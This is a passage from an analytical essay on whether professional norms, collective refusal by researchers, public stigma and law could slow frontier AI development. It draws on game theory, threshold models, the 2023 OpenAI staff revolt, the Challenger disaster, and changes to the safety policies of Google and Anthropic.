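Companies would also need time to replace researchers who refused to do the work. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), training more human researchers takes years, whereas a company with AI researchers as capable as people could quickly add more of them by adding computing power. A sudden refusal would therefore slow companies most at the start. They would recover as they trained newcomers, or much sooner if AI systems could do the work.

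Computing power might also substitute for people by allowing more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all and high when it can do so easily. Counting all research computing power gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that a company could make up for lost staff by buying chips. But counting only experiments near the scale of frontier models gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and suggests that it could not.

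How AI labour combines with human labour matters just as much. The 15-month figure comes from adding the two together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead treats research as a set of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. In the extreme case where research needs human and AI labour in fixed proportions, AI systems could not make up for the missing people at all, and 12 months of progress would again take 22.7 months. But in the paper's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves, so human researchers would lose this leverage over time.

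Researchers still seem to have the power to slow frontier AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if research productivity rose by at least 15% for each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities. They roughly estimate that the actual rise has been 9% per point since companies began using coding agents, and they think it has been increasing.

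Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. That figure would be better evidence of how much a refusal by researchers could achieve than any survey of their opinions. It would still be incomplete evidence, because companies also improve capabilities by training with more computing power. A company that had lost most of its researchers could still use its existing methods to train a larger model.

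Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become "far less effective" once AI systems can automate AI research. He also thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a more efficient training method. A consensus that forms three years from now may therefore come too late to slow progress much.

### When each side waits for the other

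Many researchers and executives say they would slow down if others did. People often call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe that view using two countries that each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

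Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because they think racing endangers even the winner. They say racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but each side can influence what the other does.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses a two-sided game to show how the risk of destruction changes the payoffs from building powerful AI. A side that builds a system loses one unit. If only one side builds, it takes ten units from the other, unless the system destroys everything and both lose ten. The table gives one side's average payoff if there is a 50% chance of destruction whenever anyone builds.

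| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. Holding back is better than building if the rival also holds back (0 against −1), but worse if the rival builds (−10 against −6). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would abstain if assured that the other would too. It is also called the stag hunt, the subject of Skyrms's *The stag hunt and the evolution of social structure* (2004). Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either might settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will turn up.

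Beliefs about risk determine which game people think they are playing. With Grace's payoffs, the AI race is an assurance game only if the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each side builds regardless of what the other does, and above 90%, neither builds. Grace says the numbers are made up, and the lower limit is very sensitive to them. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower limit falls to about 8%. Two researchers who care equally about humanity could then disagree about racing only because one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%.

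Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to see AI development as an assurance game, in which each player would stop if all the others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and he said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on even if everyone else stopped, so his answer doesn't fit Transformer's description of the executives' position as a prisoner's dilemma. But a pause on his terms would be nearly as hard to achieve as in that game, since a single holdout would break his condition.

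Assurance requires what philosophers call common knowledge. Each person has to be willing, know that the others are willing, know that the others know this about one another, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. Both of them already know this, and he can see from her face that she knows, but saying it aloud removes any doubt either has about what the other knows.

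A public letter can do the same for researchers, and John Schulman hoped the one he signed in 2026 would. But that letter did not show that its signatories would stop if others did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

### Thresholds and cascades

Unlike a company or a country, an individual researcher who quits barely changes the chance of a catastrophe, so the decision depends more on how many colleagues would leave too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the classic account of such choices. In its model, each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

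Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one participant.

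The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would describe one as a mob and the other as decent citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. The lack of a mass refusal among AI researchers therefore does not show that they approve of their work. For example, no wave of resignations seems to have followed Jacob Coxon's. Perhaps few researchers agreed with him strongly enough to leave, or perhaps many would have left, but only after fifty others had.

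The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. In Granovetter's model, each person joins a riot once the share of people already taking part reaches that person's threshold. Suppose the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about four people, but if it is 13, nearly everyone joins. No survey of AI researchers could measure their thresholds precisely enough to detect such a small difference.

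Granovetter also applied his threshold model to strikes and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, junior staff, employees whose visas depend on their jobs and anyone waiting for shares to vest would probably also have higher thresholds. Secrecy makes collective refusal harder, because researchers can't respond to refusals at other companies if they don't hear about them.

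A conditional pledge could overcome a gap in the thresholds. In the crowd where the riot stopped at one person, 51 people have thresholds of 50 or lower. If they all signed a promise to act once 50 had signed, they would all act, whereas without the pledge only the first would. Chance can help too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reran the model with people who occasionally act before their threshold is reached or fail to act afterward. A little of this randomness made the results more predictable, because somebody usually filled the gap, and it could start a cascade in a group where nobody had been willing to go first. The effect was stronger in larger groups.

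Both papers are theoretical. Joining a riot is also easier than refusing to work on frontier AI, because rioters can go home the next day, while researchers who abstain have to keep turning down the work for years as rivals offer more and more money for it.

### The OpenAI staff revolt

Employees of an AI company have shown once that they can act together very quickly. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of that day, 747 had signed, or 97% of a staff that The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts at 770. Altman returned within days, and most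 of the directors who had dismissed him left.

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to choose a chief executive, but the staff overrode it by threatening to leave. A company whose main asset is its researchers could hardly ignore that threat. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce competing to hire OpenAI's staff, which suggests that other companies also thought them hard to replace.

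The revolt shows how much leverage researchers have, but they used it to restore Altman, under whom OpenAI had been developing its models quickly. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and explained little else, so the revolt was not about safety. Still, a board created to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits lost to employees who wanted the company to continue under Altman.

The employees also had advantages that researchers refusing to do dangerous research would lack. They could expect jobs at Microsoft doing much the same work, so they had little to lose by threatening to leave. Many were also about to sell shares, and the crisis put that sale at risk. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors, too, were trying to bring Altman back. Researchers who threatened to leave unless their company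 stopped automating AI research would face opposition from investors, and could not carry out the threat by doing the same work for a rival.

### The case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that the public could ostracize AI researchers even though their colleagues do not. He predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would make people angry, and that they would then come to see AI research as evil. He expected relatives to be ashamed of AI researchers, and landlords, banks and investors to avoid them. He thought this could slow AI more than even a strict government moratorium.

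The argument depends partly on AI researchers being used to prestige and having little experience of being disliked. They also have other well-paid options, such as cybersecurity or game development, so many might leave a stigmatised field. Disgust would then spread to the companies that supply the field with chips, cloud computing or legal advice. Laws against the work would follow, as Miller thinks they did with chemical weapons and human cloning, and people who thought the work evil would report anyone who broke them.

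The anger Miller expects would be an informal sanction but not a professional norm, because it would come mostly from people outside the occupation. It therefore avoids one weakness of peer disapproval, which is that peers in an AI company are doing the work themselves. But the anger would be about unemployment and fake pornography, so politicians could respond by limiting those harms without restricting the automation of AI research.

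Miller's comparison with other fields also supports both sides of the question. Researchers who study intelligence or behaviour genetics have faced hostility for decades, but their fields have continued, and Miller says that those who remain are unusually thick-skinned.

### The case for choosing slowness

Grace, who also led the AI Impacts survey, argues more broadly that people concerned about AI gave up too early on slowing it down, because they had long assumed that doing so was impossible or extreme. Societies often hold back technologies that would be valuable. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have.

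Coordination also does not always require a treaty. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even though some people find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would look strange. People also enforce some norms they don't much believe in because they fear being punished for staying silent. Grace suggests that a fairly widespread belief that AI research is bad could similarly deter many people who do not share it.

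Grace thinks a delay of a year or two could be worth having, since safety research would continue, and public opinion and relations between governments can change quickly. Grace also guessed, while admitting to little evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would produce "a decent slow-down". Several of those leaders have since said they would prefer a slower pace, so they were apparently easier to persuade than Grace's critics expected. But they have delivered only brief pauses, which is less than Grace hoped for.

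Most of Grace's examples of slowed technologies involve regulators as well as disapproval. The vaccine trials stopped because a government agency forbade them. The examples show that restraint is common, but not that a consensus of researchers can achieve it without law. Whether it can remains largely unstudied. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want an internationally enforced halt. They list about 400 questions that still need research, including what levers exist besides computing power and security.

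### Objections and replies

AI's commercial value is the most obvious obstacle. Unlike the biologists who renounced mirror bacteria, AI companies have products to sell, and each improvement brings in customers. Moral disapproval has not stopped other profitable technologies, such as the internet and video games. Miller replies that the immense benefits of human-level AI are speculative, and that other fields seemed just as promising before stigma held them back. Miller may be right about those future benefits, but customers already pay for what AI can do now. A norm against one narrow kind of work, such as letting AI systems design their successors without supervision, would be more likely to succeed than a norm against better models because it would cost companies less.

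If American researchers abstained but Chinese researchers did not, the work would move to China, or colleagues who still wanted to do it might move to a country that welcomed them. Grace doubts that national cultures differ that much, and notes that countries with very different values have been similarly cautious about many technologies. An extinction risk would threaten China too, so its government would have reason to hold back.

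Grace also built a simple model in which full caution is the best choice even against a rival who puts everything into speed. In this model, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of the cautious side's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. Full caution reduces the cautious side's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but it brings the rival's system halfway to safety. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, and Grace calls these models flawed in many ways.

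Neither reply shows that a norm in one country would spread to another. Chinese researchers would need to hear their American colleagues' disapproval and care about it, and each side would need a way to know that the other had stopped. Governments have inspectors and intelligence agencies to check this, but even they would find a ban on research hard to verify.

Disapproval also drives out the most careful people first, because they worry most about the danger and care most about what worried colleagues think. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers have serious doubts and all 30 resign, the remaining 70 can work without disapproving colleagues nearby. Similarly, more cautious companies could slow down and let reckless ones take the lead. Barnett observes that AI companies' leaders are already selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI.

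Grace replies that the builders' attitudes matter less than people think. If nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI system safe, it will be dangerous whether careful or careless people switch it on. This argument is persuasive to someone who thinks alignment is far from solved. It is much weaker if safety depends on many small decisions about testing and security, which conscientious staff probably make better. The labour model also leaves out some effects that departures can have. Someone who leaves can speak publicly, as Coxon did, and may change more minds that way than by staying.

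Many worried researchers stay in their jobs because they fear losing influence over safety. They argue that somebody who cares about the risks should be in the room when a company makes its decisions, and that capability work teaches skills that safety work needs. Grace suspects that people overrate the value of having someone who shares their views in a given job, but admits being willing to "pay a lot to be in the room to try".

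The argument is hard to test because companies rarely reveal which decisions their safety staff have changed. It also treats staying and refusing as alternatives when they can support each other. OpenAI's employees had so much influence over their board in 2023 because nearly all of them were still there and had said they would leave. A researcher who stays in order to have influence loses much of it if her managers know she would never resign over anything.

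## How professional norms erode

Even if AI researchers agreed to avoid dangerous capability work, the norm could weaken within a few years. In 2018, Google employees won a promise that the company would not build AI weapons, but Google dropped it less than seven years later. People may abandon a norm because they see others break it, get used to small breaches, or wrongly believe their colleagues don't object. The strongest objectors may leave, and competition can lead a company to rewrite its rules.

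### Seeing others break the rule

People feel freer to break a rule when they think their colleagues do. Le Maux, Necker and Rocaboy (2016), in *Cheat or Perish?*, modeled mathematically how cheating could spread through a scientific field this way. An employer pays more for high output but sees only the publications, so a less productive researcher can earn the higher salary by cheating. Apart from the risk of punishment, she is held back by her own honesty, which doesn't depend on anyone else, and by a discomfort that shrinks as the share of cheaters in the previous generation grows.

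If cheaters lose all their pay when the employer catches them, the share of less productive researchers who cheat is

**share now = 1 − r × (k − μ × share in the previous generation)**

Here *r* compares the satisfaction a researcher gets from honest pay with what she can expect from cheating, *k* is the strength of peer pressure when nobody cheats, and *μ* is how quickly that pressure falls as cheating spreads.

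Suppose everyone starts on the same salary, so nobody gains by cheating. The employer then introduces performance pay, with 100 for high output and 37.5 for ordinary output, and catches 5% of cheaters. With values from one of the paper's illustrations, *r* is about 0.58, *k* is 1 and *μ* is 0.6. In the first generation, 42% of the less productive researchers cheat because of the pay alone. The next generation faces the same salaries, but the share who cheat rises to 56% because of the previous generation's example. The share eventually settles at 64%, and about a third of that comes from the example of earlier cheaters.

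When peers have a stronger influence, the outcome can depend on the starting point, much as in Granovetter's crowds. With another set of the paper's parameter values, cheating dies out if fewer than about 49% of the less productive researchers cheat at first, and spreads to all of them if more do.

The evidence is weak for the model's main assumption, that people feel less guilt about misbehaviour when they think it is common. Le Maux and colleagues used a survey of 934 economists, in which those who admitted to more misbehaviour were slightly less satisfied with their lives. The link looked weaker among economists who thought misbehaviour was common, but that difference was not statistically significant. Life satisfaction is also a very indirect measure of guilt, since a miserable job could cause both the unhappiness and the misbehaviour.

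Brooker (2026), in *An empirical investigation into the social, psychological, and structural correlates*, offers better evidence from 4,646 researchers in five countries. The survey covered 25 questionable practices, and each respondent answered questions about nine or ten of them. Researchers more often used the practices they thought were common in their field. This was true even when Brooker compared the same person's answers about different practices, so the pattern can't be explained only by some respondents being cynical about everything.

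The causation could still run the other way, because people who cut corners may tell themselves that everyone does. Brooker also tested whether respondents copied their peers because they thought honesty would damage their careers, but that belief explained almost none of the link.

Researchers generally think worse of their colleagues than of themselves. On a seven-point scale, Brooker's respondents gave a median rating of 2.44 for how often others in their field used these practices and 0.55 for how often they did themselves. Dutch academics showed a similar gap when they rated their own and others' commitment to scientific norms. Some of the difference is probably due to respondents concealing their own conduct, but a mistaken belief about colleagues can do as much damage as a true one, because in the model a researcher who overestimates cheating would feel less discomfort about joining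 in.

A researcher can easily see which colleagues do dangerous capability work, but not which ones quietly turned it down, so the norm against it may look weaker than it is. Nobody has measured this effect among AI researchers.

### Getting used to small breaches

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes how an organisation comes to accept a practice that breaks its own safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet.

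The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design allowed for no damage to the seals, but from 1981 engineers found that gas had eroded them on some flights. They analysed the damage and concluded that the seals still had a safe margin. The shuttle flew again, and each safe flight made damage to the seals seem more normal.

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because freezing weather might stop the boosters' seals from working. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

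Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch had followed procedure and thought it was safe. Law, peers and conscience would not deter someone in that position, because a person who doesn't believe she is breaking a rule expects no penalty, loss of respect or guilt.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same drift. It traces the drift to four causes and illustrates them with the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

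| Cause of drift | In an earlier disaster | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deliver | With the launch behind schedule, engineers had to prove that it was unsafe | People who want to delay a model have to win the argument against people who want speed |
| Past success | Every safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Companies treat a release without incident as proof that their tests work |
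| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Three Mile Island's operators dealt with faults informally and did not report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not affect the decision to release a model |
| Weak outside oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The right-hand column is mostly analogy. Barkett and colleagues collected no data from inside an AI company, and they chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The cases leave out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves, so they can't show how often drift ends in disaster. The paper does cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which suggests it is common. But they acknowledge that they have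 no "smoking gun" for AI, and that the same facts would fit companies that are learning from experience.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits both readings. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that earlier tests had given false reassurance. But OpenAI then paused part of its development, whereas NASA kept flying after it found damaged seals.

Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing drift from learning by tracking how companies revise their safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and rivals' moves if they are drifting.

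### Mistaking silence for approval

Sometimes most members of a group privately object to something, but each believes the others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A researcher with doubts about a project might say nothing in a meeting because she doesn't want to seem timid. She knows why she kept quiet but takes her colleagues' silence as agreement, and they make the same mistake about her.

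A mistaken belief about what others think can eventually become true as people adjust their views to match it. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking than they were. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards this imagined norm, although the women's did not.

It's unclear whether AI researchers misread one another in this way, since nobody seems to have surveyed them about it. Brooker's results are the nearest evidence, but they concern what colleagues do, not what they approve of. After the 2026 letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation, few people at a frontier company can think they are alone in worrying. They could still be wrong about whether their colleagues would admire or pity someone who refused a project.

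### When objectors leave

A company's standards can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers object to some practice. Ten of them resign, and the company hires 50 researchers who knew about the practice when they applied and don't mind it. Objectors now make up 10 of 140 researchers, or 7%, down from 20%. Without the resignations, hiring would still have cut their share to 13%. Fast-growing AI companies could therefore lose a norm mainly through recruitment.

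Several safety researchers have left OpenAI and criticised it publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, left a month later and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders, another former employee, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. According to Barkett and colleagues, several accounts by people who left frontier companies describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible harm.

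People who object to one company sometimes join another in the same field. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Such moves could make one company more cautious and another less so, and their effect on the whole industry is uncertain.

These departures are weak evidence that standards fell. Leike and the others spoke publicly, but nobody knows how many colleagues left for the same reason without saying so, or stayed despite sharing their concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A resignation also shows only that one person found the standards too low, and they may have been too low from the start. To show that departures weakened a company's norms, researchers would have to compare its decisions before and after, which outsiders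 rarely see.

### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies mainly intended to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google called its principles "concrete standards", but Kelleher (2018) was already sceptical in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

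On 4 February 2025 Google replaced them with principles that contain no such list. The announcement, in Google's *Responsible AI*, sets out three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The company now promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

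In its announcement, Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. Fortune (2025) reported that when a reporter asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to this announcement, which did not mention the abandoned promises. The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and warned that the vague new language could permit work on weapons.

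Both accounts can be right, because a company can have an honest reason for breaking a promise. For a professional norm, the more important change is that Google replaced a ban with a judgment about benefits and risks. In 2018 it already weighed benefits against risks for technologies that might cause general harm, but it ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. Since 2025 it has weighed benefits against risks for weapons too. An engineer can usually tell whether her team is building a weapon, but she can't easily show that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Employees who wanted to repeat the Maven protest could no longer point to a rule the company had broken.

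### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It removed that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

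Anthropic gives its reasons in its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

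Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the other, all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

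Anthropic's original promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always included an exception. At first, Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025.

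Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, because breaking the old policy's promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. But the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund eventually preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep.

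The policy's record of changes allows a rough version of the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. The table shows five of the policy's many revisions.

| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations due every six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by a few employees would add little risk |
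| February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Looser | Competitors might not pause |
| April 2026 | A trust that helps to oversee the company can request outside review of risk reports | Stricter | None in the record |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Sensitive information in a growing company |

Anthropic cited competition only for the February 2026 change, so judging by its stated reasons, most of these changes look more like learning than drift. But Anthropic chose which reasons to state, and the timing sometimes suggests another. It narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic (2026) also reports that it finished one set of tests three days late, in breach of its evaluation schedule, and that its new policy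 then doubled the interval. This resembles what happened with the shuttle's seals, except that Anthropic disclosed the lapse and may well have improved its tests by allowing more time.

Anthropic's decision to drop the general commitment does not fit Vaughan's account, because the company knew what it was giving up and explained why. It also delayed a training run nine months later, so a weaker promise does not always lead to weaker conduct. But a voluntary delay gives employees less to appeal to the next time than one required by a commitment.

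### What slows the decay

A clear boundary helps because colleagues can see when somebody crosses it, but precise rules quickly become outdated in AI. Anthropic dropped some detailed testing requirements in 2024 because new research could make them obsolete, and it now considers fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. A company could instead state precisely what it will not do, such as letting a model train its successor without human review, while staying flexible about how it tests for danger. Even a clear rule will not restrain people who reject its purpose, as some founders of embryo-editing start-ups do.

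Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat past success as a precedent, not as proof of safety. Each more capable model would need its own evidence of safety, and people independent of those who want to release it would have the power to stop it. This would reverse the burden of proof in the *Challenger* case, where engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe.

Senior researchers can do more than most to maintain a norm, because junior ones tend to follow their example. A research director can set that example by cancelling a promising project to comply with the norm and telling staff why. Directors also influence pay. In one simulation by Le Maux and colleagues, with strong peer influence, raising less productive researchers' pay from 37 to 77 while the most productive still earned 100 cut the share who cheated from 88% to 39%. AI companies could similarly tie bonuses less closely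 to capability results, although nobody has tested whether that would make their researchers more careful.

Training in research integrity looks less promising, since Brooker found no relationship between it and questionable practices. Where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views, correcting the mistake may work better. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. An AI company could run an anonymous poll of its researchers and publish the results at very little cost.

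Employees also need a safe way to report breaches. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its scaling policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient for reports, and promises to protect staff who report from retaliation. If a report concerns the executive in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

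Engineers at Morton Thiokol reported their concerns through the proper channels and in time, but their managers still approved the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to deliver. Employees also can only report breaches of rules that still exist. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company should pause because its safeguards are inadequate could once have reported a breach of its policy, but continuing might no longer breach that policy if the company is in a close race with a careless rival.

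## How law and norms act on each other

Law is an obvious remedy for norms that erode, because a company can't repeal a statute the way Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. Law also changes the norms around it, for better or worse, and relies on them, because inspectors seldom learn what researchers are doing unless somebody tells them.

### How law strengthens norms

Deterrence researchers disagreed about whether losing friends and respect because of an arrest counts as an informal or a legal sanction. The sociologists Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins argued in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence* (1986) that it counts as a legal sanction, because people may look down on an arrest more than on the offence itself. A student whose friends all smoke marijuana loses no respect by smoking it, but he might lose a good deal if he were arrested. If he abstains because he fears that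 loss, the law has deterred him.

An arrest can have two other social costs. Attachment costs are damage to relationships with friends and family, and commitment costs are damage to what a person has achieved or hopes to achieve. For example, parents may send money to a student who writes bad cheques, but react very differently if the police arrest her. Deterrence depends on the reaction a person expects, which isn't always hostile. When some fathers faced arrest over unpaid child support, their relatives and partners helped them to pay.

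Williams and Hawkins criticised Paternoster and colleagues for treating the damage an arrest would do to students' futures as separate from legal deterrence. By controlling for that damage, Paternoster's team removed part of the law's effect before measuring it. The criticism seems right, but Williams and Hawkins collected no new data, so they couldn't say how large the missing part was. They also noted that enforcement could weaken a norm, because people who are arrested and then face little further punishment may decide that the offence was never serious.

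The distinction matters most for acts that people don't condemn in themselves, such as automating AI research at an AI company. Suppose that Ana's colleagues don't mind her project and that she would feel no guilt about it. Inspections give her a 30% chance of a legal penalty with a severity of 80, which adds 24 to her expected loss. If the penalty would also make her lose the respect of colleagues and future employers, with a severity of 40, her expected loss rises by 0.3 × 40 = 12. The total of 36 exceeds the project's benefit of 35, so she declines, even though nobody she knows disapproves of the research.

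There is some evidence that written rules work through colleagues in this way. Liu and colleagues found that informal controls were generally stronger than formal ones in making employees follow security rules, and that formal controls improved compliance indirectly by shaping how employees saw the informal ones. A new employee might learn from a written password policy what her team expects, and later hold herself to the same standard. However, the statistical method fits a proposed chain of causes to correlations, so it can't prove the direction of causation. For example, companies whose staff already care about security may write more rules.

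### When a fine weakens a norm

The best-known evidence that penalties can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four made no change. After twelve weeks, the six centres cancelled the fine. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

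| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals more than doubled, and they stayed high after the fine was removed. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, but the fine made them feel they were paying for a service. Tyler cites the experiment to support the wider idea that sanctions can displace motives based on people's values.

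Another explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late, rather than their morals. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that a centre would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. The fine led them to believe that the worst they faced was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after the centres cancelled it. For lawmakers, the danger would then lie mainly in small fines, because these reveal how little an authority is prepared to do. If fines instead displace conscience, even a well-designed penalty does hidden harm.

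Either way, the experiment is a poor guide to grave harms. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the offence was mild, the fine small and detection certain, and they suppose that a very large fine would have stopped lateness altogether. In later online surveys, people asked to imagine a similar fine said it would make them late less often, though these answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of the parents in Haifa. Payment also cannot make up for a catastrophe the way a modest sum can plausibly make up for half an hour of a teacher's time.

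### Weak threats and fair procedures

A penalty can also fail to deter because it is unlikely. Tyler reports a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a perceived risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no effect. The expected-cost formula has no such threshold, so it gives Ana's original 5% chance of a penalty a weight of 4. If Paternoster is right, the true weight is close to zero, and the 30% chance that inspections might create would only just reach the threshold. His estimate comes from research on crime, however, and people with valuable careers may well respond to smaller risks.

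Publicity is a poor substitute for enforcement. One advertised crackdown reduced drunk driving until drivers realised that the police still caught few of them. Tyler recommends concentrating resources on the people and places where the risk is highest. That should be easier for frontier AI than for most crimes because so few companies develop it.

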